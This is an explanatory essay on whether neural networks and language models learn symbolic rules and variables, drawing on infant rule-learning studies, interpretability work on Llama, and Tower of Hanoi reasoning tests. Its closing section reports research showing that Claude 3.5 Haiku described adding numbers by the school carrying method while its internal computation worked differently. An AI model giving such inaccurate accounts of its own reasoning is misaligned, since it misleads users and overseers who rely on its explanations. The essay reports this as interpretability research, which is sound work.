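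The opposing view is that a network that succeeds is only implementing symbols. Test scores can't settle this, since a symbolic model predicted people's answers as well as the network did. The network's complete failure on SCAN's longer commands suggests that it hadn't learned the general rules, because a program that can apply "twice" to a short command can apply it to a long one. It may still have learned something like variables for the cases it practised. To find out, researchers would have to look inside the network for states that bind words to roles, as Smolensky's grids do, and test the effect of changing them.

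The second side of the dilemma is not much of a problem for people building AI systems. If a network has learned to implement symbols, its designers have less reason to add a separate symbolic component. SCAN's longer commands are a better reason to consider one, because a short program with the rules for "and", "after" and "twice" would get all of them right.

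## ABA and ABB patterns: how networks come to represent variables

Researchers looking for variables inside a network need a task simple enough to trace from input to output. "Ga ti ga" and "wo fe wo" have no syllables in common, but both fit the pattern ABA, in which the third syllable repeats the first. In ABB, as in "ga ti ti", the third syllable repeats the second. Someone who knows the pattern can complete it with syllables they have never heard, so A and B have to stand for any syllable.

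### What the infants heard

In *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants*, Marcus et al. (1999) used these patterns to test whether babies can learn rules before they can talk. Sixteen infants listened to about two minutes of synthetic speech. Some heard ABA sentences such as "ga ti ga", and the others heard ABB sentences such as "ga ti ti". Then a light flashed on one side of the booth while a loudspeaker behind it repeated a sentence made of new words, such as "wo fe wo" or "wo fe fe". The experimenters measured how long each infant looked at the light. Infants often look longer when something surprises them, so longer looking during the unfamiliar pattern would suggest they had noticed the familiar one.

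The words had to be new because infants can learn a lot from statistics. Saffran and colleagues had found in 1996 that eight-month-olds are sensitive to transitional probabilities:

P(y after x) = (times y follows x) / (times x occurs)

In "The boy loves apples. The boy loves oranges", the probability of "boy" after "the" is 1, and the probability of "apples" after "loves" is 0.5. For the new words, these probabilities were all zero, whichever pattern the words followed.

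Two more experiments addressed simpler explanations. In the first experiment, some ABA training sentences, such as "ga ti ga", had the same voiced-unvoiced-voiced consonant pattern as the test sentence "wo fe wo". The second experiment used only voiced consonants in training, as in "le di le", so infants could not learn this pattern. Infants could also tell ABB from ABA just by noticing a word that comes twice in a row, so the third experiment compared ABB with AAB, which also has such a repetition.

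| Experiment | Familiar pattern | Unfamiliar pattern | Infants who looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 6.3 seconds | 9.0 seconds | 15 of 16 |
| ABA and ABB, voicing controlled | 5.6 seconds | 7.35 seconds | 15 of 16 |
| AAB and ABB | 6.4 seconds | 8.5 seconds | 16 of 16 |

Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants learn in at least two ways, by tracking statistics and by acquiring rules with variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third". Both would be implicit, like the supposed rule for the past tense.

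### Why a simple recurrent network failed

Marcus and colleagues also tried the task on simple recurrent networks, then a popular model of language learning. Such a network reads one word at a time and predicts the next. After each word, it copies its hidden units' activity into a "context" layer, which feeds back into the hidden units at the next step and serves as a short memory.

Suppose that each word has its own input unit. Training changes the weight from unit i to unit j by

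Δw_ij = η δ_j a_i

where δ_j is the error signal that reaches unit j. The unit for "wo" stays off throughout training, so a_i is 0 and the weights leading out of it never change. At the output, "wo" is never the right answer, so training only teaches the network not to predict it. After "wo fe", the network has no reason to expect "wo" again. Coding words by their sounds would let it use the voicing pattern in the first experiment, but would not help in the other two.

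Marcus and colleagues blamed the lack of variables in popular neural network designs, not neural networks in general. They mentioned a less common design by Hummel and Holyoak that has variables.

Other modellers took this as a challenge, and *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* (Alhama and Zuidema, 2019) lists ten alternative neural networks. Negishi, for example, coded words with numbers for the height of the vowel and for where in the mouth the speaker forms the consonant. The network made larger errors on the unfamiliar pattern, much as the infants looked longer. Marcus replied that a unit that can hold any number already works as a variable, because a connection with a weight of 1 will copy the unit's value. Alhama and Zuidema doubt this because the number has to pass through nonlinear hidden units, which would change it.

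The same question arises for a network by Shultz and Bale. According to *Neural networks discover a near-identity relation to distinguish simple syntactic forms* (2006), it tells the patterns apart by detecting that two words are nearly identical. Subtraction is one way to do this. If each word is a single number, a hidden unit with a weight of +1 from the first word and −1 from the third receives

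x₁ − x₃

which is 0 for every ABA sentence, whatever the words. A critic could call this a variable in disguise, and a defender could call it ordinary arithmetic on similar inputs.

Some researchers doubted that the infants had learned abstract rules. McClelland and Plaut described several ways statistical learning could explain the looking times. Elman, who had introduced the simple recurrent network, argued that it could generalise as the infants did. Vilcu and Hadley disputed this in *Generalization In Simple Recurrent Networks*.

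### Later experiments with infants

The result that all these models tried to explain has since become doubtful. In *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with the original syllables and 96 infants at four Dutch laboratories. They found no difference in how long the infants looked during the two patterns. Rabagliati and colleagues had earlier combined more than 60 studies of rule learning and found an overall effect, but the results varied widely and there were signs that failed experiments had gone unpublished.

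*ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambașu and colleagues, 2025) then tested 839 infants aged five to twelve months in 30 laboratories. It found no significant effect overall and no evidence of rule learning in 30 of the 31 samples. A Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence that the effect was absent, not just undetected. A follow-up, *Brief Report*, tested 86 of these infants twice, six months apart, and also found no evidence of rule learning.

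Infants might still be able to learn such rules. Looking time is an indirect measure, and some experiments have found that infants prefer the familiar pattern, so opposite preferences could cancel out in an average. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, acknowledge that larger samples can't fix some limits of infant research methods. Chance is also a poor explanation for the original result, in which 46 of 48 infants showed the same preference. But if the ability were that robust, it should have shown up in hundreds of other infants. The original experiment is now weak evidence that babies can handle variables.

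It remains a useful task for machines, because adults can easily complete such patterns with arbitrary words.

### From words to variables and back

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the task to Llama3-70B, a language model that Meta released in 2024. Each prompt contained two complete examples and a third without its last word, with separators between the words. Here is a prompt of this kind:

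lamp river lamp
coin grape coin
violin mud

The next word should be "violin". Yang and colleagues chose the words at random, so knowing about lamps or violins would not help. Llama got 95% of 2,000 such prompts right. A model that picked at random between the last two words would get about 50%.

They traced this success to three kinds of attention head. A head is one of many units in each layer of a transformer that move information between positions. At every position it computes three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query at position i with the key at each position j that it can see, and converts the matches into shares of attention:

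α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

output_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

where d is the length of the query and key lists. If there are only two positions, and the scores inside exp are 4 and 0, the first position gets e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or 98% of the attention. The queries and keys determine where the head looks, while the values determine what it brings back. It adds its output to the residual stream, a running list of numbers at each position. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare this stream to a shared memory that every layer can read and add to.

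Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, convert words into variables. At the second "lamp", the query matches the key of the first "lamp". In Yang and colleagues' account, the retrieved value mainly represents the position of the match in the example, with little information about lamps. The output therefore means something like "same as the first word", which is the role of A. At the second "coin", these heads produce a similar output. If the line had been "lamp river river", the last word would have matched the second, and the output would have represented B.

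Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, predict the next variable. At the end of the prompt, they attend to the last word of each complete example. The variable there is A both times, so they predict A. Ordinary induction heads do something similar with words. If "Sally" followed "Aunt" earlier in a text, they make "Sally" more likely when "Aunt" appears again. That doesn't help here, because "mud" has not appeared before. A head's score as an ordinary induction head was almost unrelated to its score as a symbolic one (r = 0.13).

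In the later layers, retrieval heads convert the variable back into a word. They find "violin", the word in the A position of the unfinished line, and copy it to the output. Programmers call this dereferencing, which means following a pointer to a place in memory and fetching its contents.

### Telling a variable from a word

Attention shows where a head looks but does not establish what its output represents. To test that, Yang and colleagues copied internal activity from one prompt into another. Suppose the second prompt is

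river lamp lamp
grape coin coin
mud violin

It follows ABB, but the answer is still "violin" and each complete example still ends with the same word. The variable differs because "violin" is now B.

Researchers can then copy a head's output from this prompt to the same place in the first one. If the output represents the word "violin", the answer stays the same. If it represents B, the answer should change to "mud", the second word of the unfinished line. "Mud" is not the right answer to either prompt, so a head that only transferred the second prompt's answer could not produce it.

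Another comparison picks out heads that represent words. It keeps the ABA examples of the first prompt but ends with "mud violin", so that the correct answer is "mud". Together, the two comparisons make opposite predictions:

| What the copied activity represents | Answer after copying from the ABB prompt | Answer after copying from the ABA prompt that ends in "mud violin" |
|---|---|---|
| The variable | mud | violin |
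| The word | violin | mud |

Yang and colleagues measured the change in logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next words before converting them into probabilities. When the expected new answer is "mud", the effect is

s = (mud − violin, after copying) − (mud − violin, before copying)

If the logits for "mud" and "violin" are 9 and 12 before copying, and 11 and 10 afterwards, then s = 1 − (−3) = 4.

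The effect of copying a variable appeared in the early layers at the last word of each example, and in the middle layers at the end of the prompt. The effect of copying a word appeared later, also at the end of the prompt. We would expect this order if Llama converts words to variables, predicts a variable and converts it back to a word. Yang and colleagues then switched off the heads with the highest scores, a few at a time, and the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off low-scoring heads in the same layers instead, they had to remove nearly all the heads to lower the probability as much.

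Llama therefore passes the most demanding test of rule following on this task. It has internal states that represent the variables, and changing them changes the answer as the other rule predicts. The heads may represent only "first" and "second", but a place that can hold any word is a variable in the relevant sense.

These variables are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads keep some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain why content influences language models' judgements of logic, as it does people's. They copied activity only between prompts that Llama had answered correctly, so their results don't explain the 5% it got wrong.

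### Training networks on the patterns alone

Llama learned from so much text that it is hard to tell what led it to develop these heads. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained much smaller transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. Each prompt had one complete example and the first two words of another.

To measure whether a network represents the rule separately from the words, they recorded the residual stream at the third word, where ABA and ABB examples first differ. They averaged this activity over 1,000 ABA prompts to get e_A, and over 1,000 ABB prompts with the same words to get e_B. In a new ABA prompt, they replaced the activity z at that position with

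z − e_A + e_B

in every layer at once, and did the reverse in ABB prompts. The flip rate is the percentage of prompts for which the network then gives the answer that the opposite rule requires. A high flip rate means that the same change works for many different words.

| What Li and Webb varied | Less diverse training | More diverse training |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different training prompts | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
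| Vocabulary | 50 words: 0%; 100 words: 5% | 500 or more words: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Words with a fixed role in training | All words: near 0% | No words: 98% |

The first comparison is the least informative, because the networks trained on only a few prompts could not answer new ones anyway. In the comparison of rules, the number of rules is not the only difference, because the ten rules use five-word patterns such as ABABA and ABCCC.

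The last row concerns what Li and Webb call role-token bias. If "lamp" appears only as A in training, and every other word has a fixed role too, the network can learn each word's role without comparing words within a prompt. Networks trained this way were nearly always right on prompts with the usual roles. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, the network with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, but networks with larger vocabularies still did well, perhaps because learning one comparison is easier than learning thousands of separate roles.

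This fits Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield's finding that varied examples help people, as well as transformers, to learn a rule.

### Right answers before the rule

With a vocabulary of 50 or 100 words, the networks learned to answer new prompts correctly while their flip rate was still close to zero. Li and Webb attribute this early success to a shortcut based on the statistics of individual words.

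Some arithmetic shows why small vocabularies make memorising easier. With V words and two rules, there are

2 × V × (V − 1)

possible complete examples. Each of these networks had a training set of two million prompts. With 50 words there are only 4,900 possible examples, so each one appears about 400 times on average. With 100 words, each appears about 100 times. With 500 words the average falls to four, and with 10,000 words at least 99% of the possible examples never appear. This doesn't reveal exactly what the shortcut was, but the opportunity to learn examples individually shrinks sharply between 100 and 500 words, which is also where the flip rate jumps.

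The networks eventually stopped using the shortcut. Li and Webb kept training them long after their accuracy had levelled off, and the flip rate eventually rose sharply. Researchers call this kind of delayed switch to a more general solution grokking.

A smaller network learned the task without first relying on the statistical shortcut. When they first reached 95% accuracy with 50 words, the standard twelve-layer network had a flip rate of 0% and a two-layer network had a flip rate of 96%. The smaller network took longer to reach that accuracy, and Li and Webb think it lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. A psychologist who saw only the two networks' answers at that point would have missed that they solved the task in very different ways.

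### A plain network without attention

Attention seems well suited to this task because it compares words with one another and separates the information used for matching from the information a head retrieves. Li and Webb tested whether these features are necessary by removing them one at a time, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The flip rate was still 100% when each position had its own weights in the layers between attention steps, and also when queries, keys and values were all the same. It averaged about 90% when a small network replaced the multiplication of queries and keys.

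They then removed attention altogether. A plain network received the whole prompt as one long list of numbers and passed it through four blocks of hidden units. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, although it took about twice as many training steps as the transformer to reach its maximum accuracy.

This is strong evidence that a network doesn't need the transformer's design to represent the rule abstractly. It is less clear how the plain network uses that representation. The network has no separate stream for each word, so Li and Webb had to change its whole hidden state at once, and they leave open how it carries out the rule.

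The plain network also had an advantage over the simple recurrent network of 1999. Li and Webb drew the training and test prompts from the same vocabulary, so training had already adjusted the weights for each word in the test, but the 1999 network was tested on words whose input weights had never changed. Allowing familiarity with the separate words seems fair, since infants have heard many syllables before they enter a laboratory, but it makes the problem easier, even though the combinations are new.

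Even Li and Webb's ordinary transformers reproduced only part of what Yang and colleagues found in Llama. They developed symbol abstraction heads, but not symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Instead, they stored the two words of the unfinished example in separate parts of the residual stream and used a rotation to select one of them. As a simplified picture, let x stand for the first word and y for the second, and suppose that the output reads the second place in (x, y). For ABB, the network leaves the pair alone and reads y. For ABA, it turns the pair by 90 degrees:

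(x, y) → (−y, x)

and reads x. Li and Webb suspect that Llama's other heads develop only when training includes more rules or more uncertainty about which rule applies. Their prompts had just one complete example, so the networks had no series of examples from which to predict the next variable.

Diversity also mattered in another task. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network has to answer "tall", so it must track which description belongs to whom. Language models can do this by adding the same internal tag to a name and its description, a simpler method than Smolensky's tensor products. Li and Webb swapped the tags and measured how often the answer flipped. The rate fell from 100% to 44% as more words had fixed roles in training. A plain network again reached 100%.

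### Symbols as a description of the problem

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025; published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026) offers a way to reconcile symbolic and neural accounts, using the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between three levels of explanation. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses, and the implementation level describes how they work physically. In bird flight, for example, aerodynamics explains why wings produce lift, while feathers, muscles and bones explain how a particular bird flies.

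They argue roughly as follows:

1. Researchers inferred that the mind uses symbols because people combine ideas, produce new sentences and learn quickly from a few examples.
2. Neural networks now do these things too, without built-in symbols.
3. The behaviour therefore no longer shows that people's mental processes are symbolic.
4. But the networks learned from language, computer code and other data that symbolic systems had generated. Symbols are still needed to describe the problem they learned to solve.

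Griffiths and colleagues conclude that symbolic systems belong mainly at the computational level, and that networks may describe how people approximate them. This would explain why people are roughly logical but make mistakes that no logic program would make.

The third step is convincing. One of Li and Webb's networks relied on a shortcut and was as accurate as one that represented the rule, so behaviour can mislead. But the division between levels is less tidy in Llama, where variables appear in the process itself. An algorithmic description of how it completes "violin mud" has to mention a state that stands for A, because changing that state changes the answer. Taylor Webb, who co-wrote all three papers, and his co-authors on the 2025 article allow for this possibility. They say that support for symbols as part of the process needs new kinds of evidence, including a better understanding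 of how networks might implement symbols. Yang and colleagues provide some of that evidence for language models, though not for people.

### Whether a learned symbol vindicates symbols

In a 2022 exchange in the magazine *Noema*, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI researchers Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun had disagreed about what such a discovery would mean. Browning and LeCun argue in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* that the real dispute is whether engineers have to build in the ability to manipulate symbols or a system can learn it, and they think a system can learn it. They favour the view that people invented symbols to coordinate their activities, and that private reasoning with symbols developed later from the public use of words and numbers. They worry that a built-in symbolic module would limit a network that could find better solutions by itself.

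*Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, on the blog infinitefaculty, develops a similar view. People learn with effort to use external symbols, such as written equations. With practice, they can do some of the same work in their heads, though they still make mistakes.

In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus replies that how a system acquires an ability is a separate question from how it works afterwards. A network that learns to manipulate symbols still manipulates them, and "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid." He therefore reads Browning and LeCun's position as a concession to Fodor. He also says he never ruled out learning, but he thinks something must be innate, either symbol manipulation or a mechanism for acquiring it.

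Marcus is right that a variable learned by a network is still a variable. But his use of "hybrid" obscures whether a designer has to connect a neural component to a symbolic one, and nobody had to do that for Llama. Its variables and words are both patterns of numbers in the same residual stream, and one training process produced the heads that handle them. Some of those heads specialise in variables and others in words, but if a hybrid needs separate components, as in Sun's proposal, Llama is not a hybrid.

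His prediction about current designs has been less accurate. In 2022 he divided systems into those with built-in symbols, those that can acquire symbols and those that can't, and placed deep learning in the last group, with some caveats. At least for ABA and ABB patterns, both Llama and Li and Webb's networks belong in the second group, because they acquired symbols. He based one of his arguments for innateness on the infant experiment, which later studies have failed to reproduce.

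The argument from efficiency is stronger. Li and Webb's transformer needed about 20,000 training steps of 24 prompts each, or nearly half a million prompts, to learn two patterns that an adult can learn from a couple of examples. Llama also needed only two examples, but both it and the adult had already learned a great deal from other material. Still, the transformer learned about twice as fast as the plain network, so built-in structure can make variables faster to learn even when it isn't necessary.

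## Tower of Hanoi: language models that write out their steps

Completing an ABA pattern takes one step, but many problems that people solve by deliberate thought take hundreds, each depending on the one before. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle shows how well language models handle such problems. It has three pegs and n disks of different sizes. The disks start on the first peg, stacked in order of size with the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disk at a time from the top of a stack and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

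*SmartPlay* (2023), a benchmark that tests language models on games, gives the usual recursive solution:

1. Move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg.
2. Move the largest disk to the destination.
3. Move the n − 1 disks from the spare peg onto the largest.

Steps 1 and 3 are smaller versions of the same puzzle. If M(n) is the number of moves for n disks, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1

and since M(1) = 1, the total is 2ⁿ − 1. No solution is shorter, because the largest disk can't move to the third peg until all the others are on the second. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575.

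Someone who uses the recursive rule has to keep track of a series of unfinished goals. Another method produces the same sequence of moves but needs almost no memory. On every odd-numbered move, the player moves the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed cycle. If the number of disks is even, the cycle runs from the first peg to the second, then the third, then back to the first. If the number is odd, it runs the other way. On every even-numbered move, the player makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. For anyone who knows this method, the only difficulty is carrying it out hundreds of times without a mistake.

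### Text as working memory

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of operations in sequence before it has to produce a token. Chain of thought gets round this limit. The model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and each new token depends on everything written so far. If x is the question, z the written reasoning and y the answer, then

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) p(y | x, z)

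In practice the model usually writes one z and bases its answer on it. Once the model has written that disk 1 is on peg 3, it can use this fact in later steps without working it out again. The text serves as a working memory that the model fills one item at a time. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, cite proofs that chain of thought increases the range of problems a transformer can solve.

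At first, users obtained such reasoning by asking for it or by showing examples. Since 2024, companies have also trained "reasoning models" to do it well, using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks each final answer against a known solution, a set of software tests or a proof checker. In a simple version,

change in weights ∝ Σ_i (R_i − R̄) ∇ log p(z_i, y_i | x)

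where R_i is 1 if attempt i is correct and 0 if not, R̄ is the average over the attempts, and ∇ gives the direction in which to change the weights to make that attempt more probable. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Each success then counts for 0.75 and each failure for −0.25, so the training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the rest less likely. The reward depends on the answer alone. Nothing in this procedure checks that the written steps are the ones that produced it.

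People often call this System 2 reasoning, which is partly right. The models are slower when they reason, they write the steps in words, and the text serves some of the functions that Evans and Stanovich assign to working memory. But users can run Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, with or without extended reasoning, and the same weights produce both the quick answer and the slow one. The network predicts each token of the slow answer in one quick pass. This is closer to Smolensky's single network that works in two ways than to Sun's separate modules.

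### Where accuracy collapsed

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to test how far this kind of reasoning extends. They chose puzzles because they could make them harder without changing the rules and check every move with a simulator. In Checker Jumping, two sets of checkers have to swap places. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, with limits on who may be together. In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks.

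"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a standard model built on the same base. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. On the easiest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found the right solution early, then kept exploring wrong ones. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the extra reasoning helped. On the hardest puzzles, both kinds of model scored zero.

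On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, although they were well below their output limits. This decline was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weakest in Claude.

Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy hardly changed, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They found the same with Checker Jumping, whose solution is less well known. This is the most interesting result for the question of rule following, because an instruction that a system can follow should change its behaviour. But the models may already have had the right algorithm, in which case including it in the prompt would add nothing.

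In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus took the results as support for his long-standing view that these models can't reason reliably beyond the distribution of their training data. Some of the findings suggest that familiarity matters. Claude was nearly perfect on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger versions of River Crossing are rare on the web.

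### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, argued that the experiments had measured other things. One of its objections is plainly right, because the original River Crossing tests included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), any number of pairs can cross with a boat for four or more, but with a smaller boat for k people, at most 2k − 1 pairs can cross, which means five pairs for a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted their analysis to solvable cases, and point out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards anyway.

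Lawsen also argued that long solutions exceed the models' output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit can fit a solution for twelve disks but not thirteen. Eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit can't explain a collapse there. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that models cut their answers short before reaching the limit, citing one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early would explain incomplete answers but not illegal moves, and in the eight-disk puzzle the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

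*BeyondBench* (2025) shows a failure of this kind by Qwen3-4B, a small model without extended reasoning. The puzzle had seven disks, which takes 127 moves to solve. The first 22 moves were correct. On move 23, when it should have moved the smallest disk, the model tried to move disk 5 onto a smaller one. It continued with illegal moves until move 63, then wrote that all the disks had reached the target peg. A six-disk puzzle takes 63 moves, so the model may have reproduced the length of a more familiar solution while losing track of where the disks were.

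In the most important experiment, Lawsen asked models for a program instead of a list of moves. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, wrote a short function that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Lawsen reports very high accuracy but ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs probably appear in the training data, so the models may only have to recall one. Even so, if a model can produce the correct algorithm but can't carry it out over 255 moves, it must be failing at something other than finding the rule.

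### How small errors add up

A solution is correct only if every move is. If each move is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(all correct) = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

With 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would complete the 1,023 moves for ten disks without an error only about 36% of the time. The table gives the chance of a perfect solution for several numbers of disks.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
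|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a small, constant error rate per move makes accuracy appear to collapse suddenly as disks are added. This undermines an argument in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026). They tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. Accuracy often fell by more than half once a puzzle passed a certain size, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. They had expected accuracy to decline gradually with real algorithmic reasoning and collapse abruptly with pattern matching. But the formula above, which they also give, predicts an abrupt decline even for a system that follows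 the right algorithm and occasionally makes a mistake.

Constant, independent errors don't quite fit the evidence either. A first error around move 40 would suggest an accuracy of about 97.5% per move. At that rate a model would solve the five-disk puzzle less than half the time, but Claude solved it almost every time. Errors must become more likely as the puzzle gets larger or the text gets longer.

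Raju and Netrapalli propose a reason. In their account, attention never falls exactly where it should, and some of it goes to irrelevant tokens. These small errors accumulate over a long text, and the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, the amount of noise, and q, the number of directions in which the noise can push the output. When q = 2 it reduces to

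accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

where c is the number of moves. Take r = 0.0001 as an illustration. Accuracy is then almost 100% for 31 moves, 46% for 127 and 14% for 255. Independent errors that gave the same 46% for 127 moves would allow only 83% for 31. The new formula thus keeps accuracy high for short tasks and makes it fall more steeply afterwards, as it did for Claude.

To test this, Raju and Netrapalli asked two Gemini 2.5 models and DeepSeek-R1 for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They labelled the disks in random order, so that a memorised solution would be useless, and supplied a rule for choosing the disk: write the move number in binary and find the last 1. Move 4 is 100 in binary, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. The results fit the formula well, and Raju and Netrapalli conclude that the models accumulate small errors but do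 not stop reasoning. A curve with two adjustable numbers can't establish that attention is the cause, since other sources of noise might produce the same shape. But the fit shows that a missing ability isn't needed to explain the collapse.

The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where the errors followed no smooth curve. The model may have been using different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt made it follow one method, the formula fitted.

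### A million moves without an error

If long texts cause the errors, a model should make fewer errors when it handles only one move at a time. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used this idea in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) to solve the puzzle with 20 disks. Their system, MAKER, makes a separate call to a language model for each move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current positions of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting positions, which go into the next prompt.

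MAKER also makes the model vote. It samples answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and no voting, the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵. Voting with k = 3 raises it to about 99.9%. The required k grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of moves.

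This calculation assumes that votes are independent, but real errors can be correlated. To reduce this correlation, MAKER discards answers that are unusually long or badly formatted, which tend to contain mistakes. One step still needed 18 rounds of voting, but the system completed the puzzle without an error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that does not produce extended reasoning. The error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, unlike when a model writes out the whole solution at once.

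Shojaee and colleagues found that giving models the strategy made little difference, but their models had to carry it out in one long text. In MAKER, the model could follow the same kind of instruction a million times. This is good evidence that the earlier models failed because of how they had to execute the strategy, though it doesn't show whether they could have discovered it.

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. In *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), models solved the puzzles one step at a time, again with the strategy in the prompt. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every step. But in larger versions of Checker Jumping, a few steps went wrong more than half the time. If the right answer has a probability of only 0.4, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its chance of winning to 23%, and requiring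 a lead of ten lowers it to less than 2%.

Pushkin and Abbé's solution gives the model back enough context to notice where a move leads, but not so much that errors accumulate. When votes on a step disagree, the model predicts several moves ahead from the current position and from the one before it, and the system counts votes from these overlapping predictions. With this method, o4-mini solved Checker Jumping with 13 checkers on each side, whereas it failed beyond 11 when it predicted each step in isolation. GPT-5.2, at a low reasoning setting, solved the version with 17 on each side in 80% of runs.

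A model that can write and run a program avoids the difficulty entirely, because the computer can work out the moves. Raju and Netrapalli say that language models easily write code for all the tasks they studied. In practice, then, the 2025 collapse limits only models that have to write every move themselves. The 2026 tests without tools also used models that are already at least a generation old, so we can infer little about the latest models from the exact puzzle sizes at which the older ones failed.

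### What the surrounding program contributes

MAKER combines a language model with surrounding code, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls a harness. A harness may build prompts, process answers, call tools and keep track of the state of a task. MAKER's harness uses exact rules to carry the positions from one call to the next and count the votes.

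This is a hybrid system, but it divides the work differently from Sun's proposal. The network applies the explicit rule, a job Sun gives to the symbolic level, while the symbolic program supplies memory and error correction but no strategy for the puzzle. When a model writes a program and a computer runs it, the division is closer to the traditional one, because the computer applies the rules. This also takes far less computation, since a few lines of code can do in seconds what takes MAKER at least three million calls to a language model.

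The success of these systems suggests that long, exact procedures benefit from a component that doesn't accumulate errors. People, too, use pencil and paper for long calculations and check the result. But the systems' success doesn't show that deliberate thought requires a symbolic component, because a chain of thought can solve smaller puzzles by itself.

### Adding 36 and 59

A reasoning model writes its steps in words, so its text looks like a report of how it reached the answer. A study of simple addition shows why this can be misleading. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the internal processing of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more interpretable copy of parts of the network, followed how its units influenced one another, and checked some of the paths by changing activity in the original model.

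When the model had to give the sum of 36 and 59 immediately, it used at least two paths in parallel. One added a number near 36 to a number near 60 and estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum.

When asked how it had done this, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The traced paths did not follow this method. The model had learned to explain addition from people's written explanations and to add in whatever way reduced its errors in training, so its explanation did not have to match how it added.

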